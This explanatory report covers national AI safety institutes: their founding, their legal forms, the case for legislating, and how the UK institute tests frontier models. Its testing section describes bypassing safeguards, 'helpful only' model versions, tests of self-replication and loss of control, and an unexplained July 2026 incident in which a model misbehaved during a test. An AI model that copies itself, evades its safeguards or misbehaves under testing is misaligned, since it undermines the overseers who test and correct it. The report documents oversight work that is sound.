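# National AI safety institutes: legal status, functions, and whether they can replace or complement one another

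## What national AI safety institutes are and where they came from

A national artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government body of technical specialists that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, and by the autumn of 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or a close equivalent. Official names differ, and the British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from theirs.

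Ministers set up most of these institutes by their own decision and could close them the same way. Several countries are now deciding whether to write theirs into law, which raises the question of what legal status would add. It is also unclear whether every country needs its own testers or whether one country's institute can do another's work. This became a practical question in autumn 2026, when the White House asked US developers to withhold new models from British testers.

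### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that they share a basic design. Each is a government body with a core of technical staff. Its mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI, and it has no power to regulate. Its main activity is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The institutes also do research, help to develop standards and work with companies, academics and foreign governments.

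Frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, matter most here. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 singled them out because nobody fully understood their capabilities or could easily predict them. The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK institute addressed the same concerns in its early tests. It checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, or could carry out a series of actions on their own. It also checked how easily users could get around the models' safeguards.

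An institute can run such tests before or after a model's public release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, lets the developer fix what the testers find before the public can use the model. The US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover both, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

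Early testing depends on access to the model, which can be voluntary or compulsory. Under voluntary access, the developer agrees to the testing and can later withdraw. Compulsory access rests on a legal power to require the model or information about it. The United States relies on voluntary access. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not see what developers were agreeing to.

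Institutes can have leverage over companies even when cooperation is voluntary. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses may face tougher enforcement as a result. This is plausible, but it depends on companies believing that the government would legislate, so an institute has much less leverage if its ministers have ruled out regulation.

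### How it differs from a regulator, a standards body and a private evaluator

A regulator can impose requirements and punish a company that ignores them. An institute without such powers can report a dangerous capability in a model to the developer and the minister, but it cannot stop the release. Araujo and colleagues nonetheless count this lack of power as an advantage in the early years, because it kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights over an industry with a great deal of money at stake. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, regulates the AI market across the Union and also does much of the work of an institute. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU among the national institutes.

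An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body. A standards body produces technical specifications for a whole industry, while an institute typically produces test results and better testing methods. But testing methods can easily become standards, and some critics complained that the first institutes duplicated existing organisations. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, and one of the centre's tasks is to help industry develop voluntary standards.

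Private evaluators run many of the same kinds of test. The field grew quickly in companies and a few non-profit research organisations in late 2022 and early 2023, before any government institute existed. Private evaluators differ from institutes in who chooses the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This is overstated, since the British and American governments also do testing, but the conflict of interest is real. A government institute does not need the developer's business, and it may see sensitive information from other agencies that no private firm could obtain. However, it answers to a government, which brings different pressures.

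### From a British taskforce to a model that others copied

Britain is usually credited with the idea of a national AI safety institute. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says it was created because technical expertise was needed "in the heart of government". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding booklet from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, addressed safety but also promoted AI as a source of economic growth and better public services.

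Money and reputation attracted people governments can seldom hire. Geoffrey Irving, known for work on AI safety through debate, joined the British institute. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, joined the American one, although it had only $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024. Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024, having led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI governance the year before. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the "first wave" and trace them to the British process that led up to Bletchley.

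Other governments adapted the model to their existing institutions. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre. Canada promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 but had said little more by that autumn. France had an AI Evaluation Center, but its national policy put more weight on innovation. A Chinese AI Safety Network also existed, but Araujo and colleagues did not count it because it had so little visible government involvement.

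The institutes were never interchangeable. By autumn 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial work on evaluations, while the US institute had detailed plans. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development and would use its partners' evaluations. Araujo and colleagues expected that the EU and Canada might also rely on the UK and the US for frontier evaluations. Some institutes therefore planned, or were expected, to rely on other countries' testing almost from the start, before they had formed their international network.

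The table's British and American rows are current as of late 2026. The other rows mostly reflect the 2024 survey, and details may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Host | Founded | Named in a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | No |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | No |
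| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 2024 | None known |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Yes, the AI Act |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Designated by the Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022; took on the role in 2024 | None known |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Federal government | Announced 2024 | None known |

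South Korea founded its institute after the survey appeared, and its AI law provides for one.

### What has changed since 2024

The British and American institutes have diverged. Britain's AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and describes itself as a directorate of its department, so it is part of the ministry rather than a separate public body. The US centre still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director of the US centre lasted only days in April 2026, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

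Its reporting lines have shifted as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told ABC News that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The American centre has lost some of the distance from politics that Araujo and colleagues saw as a strength of the model.

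The centre has also changed what it publishes, though less than some coverage implies. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News describes this as an end to publishing research, which is too broad, because the centre is still issuing guidance on methods. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft about how to measure the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting some task.

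### The new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial letter deposited with the UK Parliament said this matched what the public expected of such a body, and pointed to other programmes in the department that dealt with bias.

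Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". A written statement ten days later also described the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The record mostly supports this. The early British tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology, autonomy and safeguards, but not bias. The institute did add a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence and intelligence agencies.

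The American government presented the first renaming of its institute as a break with the past. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June 2025, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would stay within NIST and continue testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

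Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as having the same core mission under a new name. There is evidence for both views. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Yet by June the centre had signed the new agreements on pre-deployment testing, and an inter-agency taskforce on national security risks that dated from the institute's first year had continued to grow.

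A second American change began on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies were to use the new term and its abbreviation, SI, in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order very probably explains the new name, although the White House announcement was about the government's vocabulary in general.

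This time the duties hardly changed. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word the six that Lutnick set out in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named NIST laboratory. Of the two American changes, the one in 2025 mattered far more, and it took only a decision by the Commerce Secretary. Congress did not vote on the new name or tasks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that Lutnick "re-established" the institute as CAISI.

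## What a statute gives an institute that a ministerial decision does not

A statute would have made Lutnick's changes to the American institute harder, but how much harder depends on what legislators put in it. They can give an institute permanent existence, a defined function, authorised funding, independence from ministers, rules for receiving and sharing confidential information, and powers to compel developers. A law can include some of these without the others, for example by making an institute permanent without giving it power over any developer.

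According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Those powers would belong to the government, and the UK institute would still have no statute of its own.

### Existence and function

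A minister who wants to close a body created by an act must persuade the legislature to repeal the act or follow a procedure that the act lays down. An institute created by ministerial decision has only the government's promise that it will continue. In the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers promised to put the earlier taskforce "on a permanent footing", but they passed no law to do so. A later government abolished the institute's parent department.

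Statutory bodies are not permanent either. British ministers can dissolve the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that Parliament created in 2022, by regulations rather than a new act once ten years have passed. A government can also remove a body's members without abolishing it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board exists by statute, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three of its members.

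If an act lists an institute's tasks, a minister cannot delete one without amending the act. The UK institute's mission, to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI, is instead set out in a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers could therefore rule out work on bias in 2025 without a vote in Parliament. They could also widen the remit without an act. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which they say would need a deliberate political decision.

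Whether a statute would have kept bias in the remit depends on its wording. A duty to study "risks from advanced AI" would allow a minister to include bias or leave it out. A precise list of risks protects the remit better but becomes outdated faster.

### Money

In the United States, Congress first authorises a body and a spending level, then appropriates the money in a separate bill, and the two amounts need not match. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. An institute could therefore have a generous budget in its founding act and receive very little money.

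Britain has no such two-step process, but the result can be similar. Acts that create public bodies commonly state that a minister "may" pay them grants, so the amount remains a yearly decision. An institute without a statute competes for money with everything else in its department's budget. In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), put the UK institute's funding at £80 million a year, compared with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

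Only legislation can impose a compulsory levy on industry, which would give an institute a steadier income. *Safety first?* (2024), by the British think tank the Ada Lovelace Institute, estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. Regulating AI might cost more, because skilled staff and computing power are expensive, so the paper suggests fees or levies like those in medicines and finance. With a levy, an institute would not have to negotiate its budget with the finance ministry every year, but its income would depend on the financial health of the companies it tests.

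### Independence

An act can protect a body from ministers by giving its leaders fixed terms, limiting the grounds for dismissing them, letting the body publish without approval and requiring it to report to the legislature. A unit inside a department has none of these protections in law. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced the UK institute's new vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This shows how close the institute is to the ministers it advises, though it is not evidence of interference and may give the testers' findings a better hearing.

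A government that promises to make a body independent later may never do so. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a group of policy researchers and academics gave the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government intended to make independent but never did. The group judged it less effective as a result, and preferred the example of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records. The Guardian is independent of the health department by statute and issues guidance, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, holds the enforcement powers.

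Statutory independence also protects a body mostly from ministers and much less from industry. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the chair. Dame Chi Onwurah, who leads the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions. An AI institute would face the same problem more often, because the people best able to run it tend to come from the companies it tests.

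### Confidential information

Developers give institutes unreleased models, and sometimes details of unpatched weaknesses, so both sides need to know who else will see them. An institute without a statute relies on contracts with each developer and on the general law of confidentiality and freedom of information. A statute can replace these with a single set of rules specifying what the institute may receive, which bodies it may share information with and for what purposes, and the penalty for a leak.

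The Tony Blair Institute's group wanted the UK institute to have a legal mandate to share information with sector regulators and the public, with protection for trade secrets. Without such a mandate, a financial or medical regulator that has to deal with products running on frontier models may have no way to learn what the institute found in those models.

Such rules can also block useful exchanges. The British cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A future AI statute that copied this list would exclude the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. But if the rules allow wide sharing, developers that cooperate voluntarily may disclose less.

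### Compulsory powers

A power to compel can cover several things. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists four separate gaps in British law: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, incident reporting and the power to halt deployment. A legislature could fill one and leave the rest open. The committee stressed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety.

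How much access testers get matters as much as whether they have a right to it, because a law that merely requires "access" might give them little more than they have now. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that testers usually sent prompts to a model through an online interface and could not examine its training data. They also could not be sure that the public would receive the version they had tested, and small later changes can alter a model's behaviour or override its safeguards. The think tank therefore wanted a power to demand the model, its training data and its documentation.

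These powers can fail even when they are well drafted. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a smaller country may struggle to enforce an order against them. The staff must also be able to use what they obtain. Training data, for example, is of little value to an institute that cannot afford to analyse it.

### Four legal forms compared

The UK institute is a unit inside a department. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement laboratory that the government owns through a company, is an arm's-length body without a founding statute. ARIA and the Office for Nuclear Regulation are both statutory bodies, but ARIA funds research and does not test products, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation is a regulator.

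| | Unit inside a department | Arm's-length body without statute | Statutory research body | Statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent existence | Minister can close it | Minister can close it, usually more slowly | Ends only by legislation or a procedure in the act | Ends only by legislation or a procedure in the act |
| Defined function | Policy paper | Framework agreement or company articles | Act | Act, which also places duties on companies |
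| Authorised funding | Share of the department's budget | Grant or contract | Act permits funding; the amount can still fall | As for a research body, often with industry fees |
| Independence | Staff answer to the minister | Own board, on terms the minister can rewrite | Act can protect appointments and publication | Act can protect both, though ministers often choose the board |
| Confidential information | Contracts and general law | Contracts and general law | Act can set sharing rules and penalties | Act can set sharing rules and penalties |
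| Compulsory powers | None of its own | None of its own | Only if the act adds them | Yes |

Real bodies do not always fit these columns. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which drugs may go on sale in Britain, but it is an executive agency of the health department and has no separate legal existence. The law gives the licensing power to ministers and the agency exercises it for them, so it has little formal independence. The National Data Guardian, by contrast, is independent but has no regulatory power.

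### When a developer refuses

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks and declines to let the institute test it.

If the institute is a unit inside a department and a developer refuses it access to a model before release, its director can ask again and the minister can call the company's chief executive. The government can also hint at legislation or point out that it is a major software customer. None of this obliges the developer to grant access. If it still refuses, the testers must wait until the model is released to the public and then use it as any customer would.

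An arm's-length body without a statute is in almost the same position. Its board may feel freer to publicise the refusal, since it does not need a minister to approve the press release. But a request from outside the ministry may carry less political weight.

An institute created by statute can respond better than one created by ministerial decision to some developers who refuse access to a model. If a developer fears leaks, the institute can point to legal penalties for disclosure. But if the developer wants to avoid a delay, the statute helps only if it lets the institute demand the model. Even then, the developer can challenge the demand in court, and a judge may not read the papers for two weeks. Unless the statute also requires the developer to delay the release, the company can launch on schedule and comply afterwards.

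A statutory regulator can forbid the release until it receives the model. A standing duty on developers to submit models a fixed number of weeks before release would work even better, because a dispute would not start with only two weeks left. A ban on a foreign developer, though, would cover only the regulator's own market, so the company could still launch everywhere else. The Tony Blair Institute's group doubted that restricting deployment in Britain alone would do much for AI safety. A national ban would achieve even less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters. And if the developer is refusing because its own government asked it to, as the White House did in autumn 2026, a legal order would leave the company facing conflicting demands from two governments.

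An institute's legal form matters most when the developer depends on the country's market and has no instructions from a more powerful government.

### The case against legislating

AI changes faster than most legislatures can amend their laws, so details fixed in statute can become outdated. The usual examples are thresholds that identify which models deserve scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, an American executive order used 10^26, and a Californian bill added a training cost of $100 million. The Tony Blair Institute's group regarded all such figures as imperfect proxies, because training may become cheaper and a small model could still have a dangerous skill. The group advised Parliament to leave thresholds, access arrangements and test methods to departments and expert bodies.

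Leaving matters to ministers works well for technical details, but ministers can later change whatever an act leaves to them, a drawback the group did not dwell on. The more flexible a statute is, the less it protects the institute. A sensible draft would fix the institute's existence and broad duties in the act and leave the numbers to regulations.

A second worry is that moving to a new legal body could unsettle staff who have other offers and might slow procedures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the UK institute's most critical asset and note that it has attracted them despite paying less than private companies. But Araujo and colleagues trace heavy procedure to responsibilities such as allocating budgets and making political appointments, where fairness and transparency matter most, and a statutory research body need not take on any of these. An act can also let a body employ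 people outside the civil service, as ARIA does, so a statute could make hiring easier.

The British government's main objection to a law is that it would lose access to AI models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December 2026, arguing that Britain, acting alone, could lose models it needs for its own defence. Constantin (2026) reported the same warning in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The EU and South Korea have both passed AI laws, so that headline is wrong if taken literally, but Reynolds's point about dependence is more serious. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

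Those figures support Reynolds only in part. Britain had no frontier AI statute, so its 7% must have other causes, and the gap between Britain and the much more heavily regulated EU is four percentage points. The voluntary system also does not secure access. By May 2024 three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the pre-release access it had asked for, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the White House's request in 2026 interrupted access for 17 days. The figures also cover regulation in general, so they cannot show how developers would react to a law that only made the institute permanent and protected developers' secrets. Reynolds was arguing against compulsory testing, and his argument does not apply to the other five components.

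Legislation also lets lobbyists and temporary majorities shape the institute. A developer could press for a narrow definition of a frontier model, or a government could write its own political priorities into the institute's functions, which the next government would find hard to remove. Ministers can do much the same without an act, as Lutnick did when he rewrote the American centre's tasks, and usually with less public debate. But the quality of parliamentary scrutiny depends on the time allowed for it. Smith complains that British ministers introduced their AI amendment at the last substantive stage of the cyber bill, leaving perhaps a single day to examine it.

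### Should the body that tests also enforce?

People who want a statute disagree about whether the institute should become a regulator. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes making the UK institute a regulator that would license the training of large models, the operation of large data centres and the building of applications on licensed models. A new board could order a developer to shut a model down. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also let the UK institute and other regulators block unsafe releases, arguing that tests mean little if nobody can act on a bad result.

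The Tony Blair Institute's group took the opposite view and wanted an independent technical body that would monitor developers and publish its findings but not punish them. Companies share more with a body that cannot fine them, and the institute's reputation rests on its expertise. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta staff contributed to the paper, and developers have an obvious interest in testers that cannot penalise them. Even so, other industries offer some support for the idea.

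A statute can let a body compel evidence without making it a regulator. The clearest example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could investigate without answering to a department whose decisions might be at fault. The board can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. An AI institute could likewise have a legal right to obtain models and leave every penalty to someone else, although it is often assumed in the AI debate that a body must either rely on goodwill or become a regulator. The comparison is limited because an institute has to persuade others to act before any harm has happened, whereas investigators arrive after a crash that everyone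 can see.

In medicines regulation, by contrast, the manufacturer normally runs and pays for the clinical trials. The MHRA and the American Food and Drug Administration assess the evidence and decide whether the drug may go on sale. Metreweli cited medicines, along with aviation, when she called for independent testing before release, but copying this system would mean less testing by government than the UK institute does now, with the burden of proof on the developer.

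The Ada Lovelace Institute, which proposes a power to block releases, itself identified a further difficulty. A regulator can weigh a drug's benefits against its harms because the drug has an intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the think tank found that current tests could not establish whether a model was safe in practice. A company could therefore challenge in court any ban that rested on such tests. The think tank responds that the power to refuse approval is what pushes regulators and companies to develop better tests. This may be right in the long run, but the first few decisions would be hard to defend.

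The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry until Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened its attention to safety. The regulator that followed still combines technical assessment with enforcement. This history suggests that the American AI centre's duty to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation on behalf of US companies is a greater concern than any future power to issue fines.

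The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that none of the other regulated sectors it has studied corresponds neatly to AI. Those sectors do suggest that access and enforcement can sit in different bodies, as long as someone has the power to act on the findings. British parliamentarians have not agreed on who should have that power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body with effective powers covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The business committee held that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

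As a stopgap, the Tony Blair Institute's group suggested that ministers could impose penalties based on the safety institute's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. The safety institute would first have to be made independent, because while it remains part of a ministry, the government that decides on the penalty also employs the people who supply the evidence.

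## How institutes test models and what research they do

An institute's findings depend heavily on what the developer hands over and how much time it allows for testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing models before release in early 2024, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the procedure in October 2024. Its later publications show how the work has grown and where it has gone wrong.

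To see what each step involves, take a developer that offers the institute a model three weeks before the planned release.

### Agreeing on access

An institute and a developer may already have a standing agreement. UK AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. Such agreements give the institute no legal right of access to the developer's next model, and the White House's request in autumn 2026 showed that a third party can interrupt access.

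UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and attributes developers' continued cooperation to the rigour of its work. Developers also benefit directly from the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But the number of models tested is weak evidence of developers' willingness to cooperate, because it may include models with public parameters, which anyone can test.

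To protect developers, the institute gives every major company and every pre-release exercise a code name, and only named staff see the details. In return, it wants a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would then mean little.

The institute asks for both the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on particular tasks. If the public version refuses to plan a cyber-attack, a tester with access only to that version cannot tell whether the model could plan one if someone later defeated its safeguards. The institute also wants regular conversations with the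 company's own evaluators. Without these conversations, it may spend the first days of a three-week testing window relearning how to get good results from the model.

Testers can learn even more from the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. After one of the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used the model's full reasoning to find out why. They considered it crucial to understanding the incident at all. A tester who saw only the model's actions could only have guessed why it took them.

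### Choosing the risks

Because three weeks is too short to test everything, the institute limited its 2024 testing to misuse, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. It chose areas where the potential harm was greatest and where government had knowledge that others lacked. By 2025 it had added a separate area, loss of control, which includes a model's ability to copy itself to other computers.

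In each area, testers map a path from a skill to a harm, for example from writing code to disabling a power supply, and base the test on that path. If they are worried about inexperienced attackers, the prompts should resemble what an inexperienced person would write, and the institute may take them from recordings of such people using a model. This preparation can require secret intelligence about real threats.

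UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a model that scores poorly on one kind could still be harmful on another that the test left out.

The institute therefore does as much as it can before the model arrives. Staff write down the methods, the comparisons and the form of the conclusions, and draft the report. Their research directors and outside advisers review all of it. Staff leave only the final prompts and tools until they have the model. This saves days and makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards just because its result is striking.

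### Three weeks of testing

Automated tests come first because they are quick. Some consist of open-ended questions, which a second model marks using a guide written by experts. The institute checks these marks against those given by people. Other tests give the model tools and a task to carry out. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it must find data hidden in a target computer system. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network that the model must work through over many steps.

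A full round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from this round alone, because its accuracy is low and the score depends on how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's abilities. In late 2024, the best supporting software raised the average success rate on a public programming benchmark by almost 40% over the same class of model with minimal support. UK AISI has since found that an agent's measured ability also changes when it is allowed more computing power. Rushed testing will therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent attacker could eventually get from the model.

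If the automated results look worrying, specialists spend another one to two weeks on the model. They tune the prompts by hand, read through individual successes and failures, and invent new ways around the safeguards. Some follow a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, while others start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. Because the work is expensive, the experts usually try each scenario only once.

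UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but they have become much harder to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break through the newer model's safeguards. Testing deadlines therefore matter more. If testers have five days and a weakness takes ten to find, they will report no weakness, and an attacker with no deadline could find it later.

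The most thorough tests can take several more weeks. They include full attacks by experts and sometimes human studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than without it. In one such study, people without scientific training used frontier models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times those of a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study measured only what people could write, and carrying out the instructions in a laboratory would require further skills, but such a result is still better evidence of the danger than any exam score.

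In the three-week case, no human study would finish before release. The American order of June 2026 encourages 30 days, which would be enough for the automated tests and the specialists' work but leave little time afterwards. The 90 days in earlier drafts would have been enough for all of this work. The institute has also considered asking developers to supply a similar model earlier, but nobody has settled how similar it would have to be for the results to apply to the released model.

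### Telling the developer and the public

The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do. The developer can strengthen a filter against a specific attack within days, but a problem that requires retraining is much harder to fix just before a launch. Some findings may be too sensitive to share in full. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a company about results that involved national security.

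The public learns less, although the institute has published separate cyber evaluations of some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models, does not rank developers and leaves out the details of the most dangerous tasks. Publishing those tasks could help an attacker, and the institute could lose access to models if it named the worst performer. Both are reasonable grounds for withholding information, but outsiders have to trust much of what the institute reports without being able to check it.

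### What the institutes have found

The main British results up to late 2025 show abilities rising quickly in every area tested.

| Measure in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
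| Completion of software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on self-replication tests | 5%, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | 40% lower, 2022 | 60% higher, 2025 |

The experts averaged 38% on the biology questions, so the best model, which scored 60% higher, got roughly three-fifths of the marks. The self-replication tests are simplified, and by the end of 2025 the institute had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted. According to the report, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the institute had found that the pace had increased and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

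In July 2026 UK AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, while a closed model stays under its developer's control. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On this measure, restricting a closed model's cyber skills delays wide access to those skills by about half a year.

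The US centre also publishes evaluations. In July 2026, it and the UK institute released a preliminary joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. British co-authorship makes this finding more convincing, because the US centre has a duty to promote American interests as well as to assess foreign rivals, and readers might reasonably discount such a finding from the centre alone.

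The UK institute has also studied how AI influences people, even though it dropped bias and free speech from its remit in 2025. In December 2025, *Science* published the institute's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released the same month, found that models were becoming more persuasive and that people were increasingly using AI to research political issues. Over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

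### Inspect

The UK institute writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework that it released as open source in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, decides how to prompt the model and which tools it may use, and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the test, which can be a single question or a long task with many actions. It can also use another model to grade the answers.

The institute has built several tools around it. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, offers dozens of ready-made tests. Other packages isolate agents from the rest of a computer system or help researchers search the long records that agents produce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. A new institute with few engineers can use them too, instead of spending a year writing its own.

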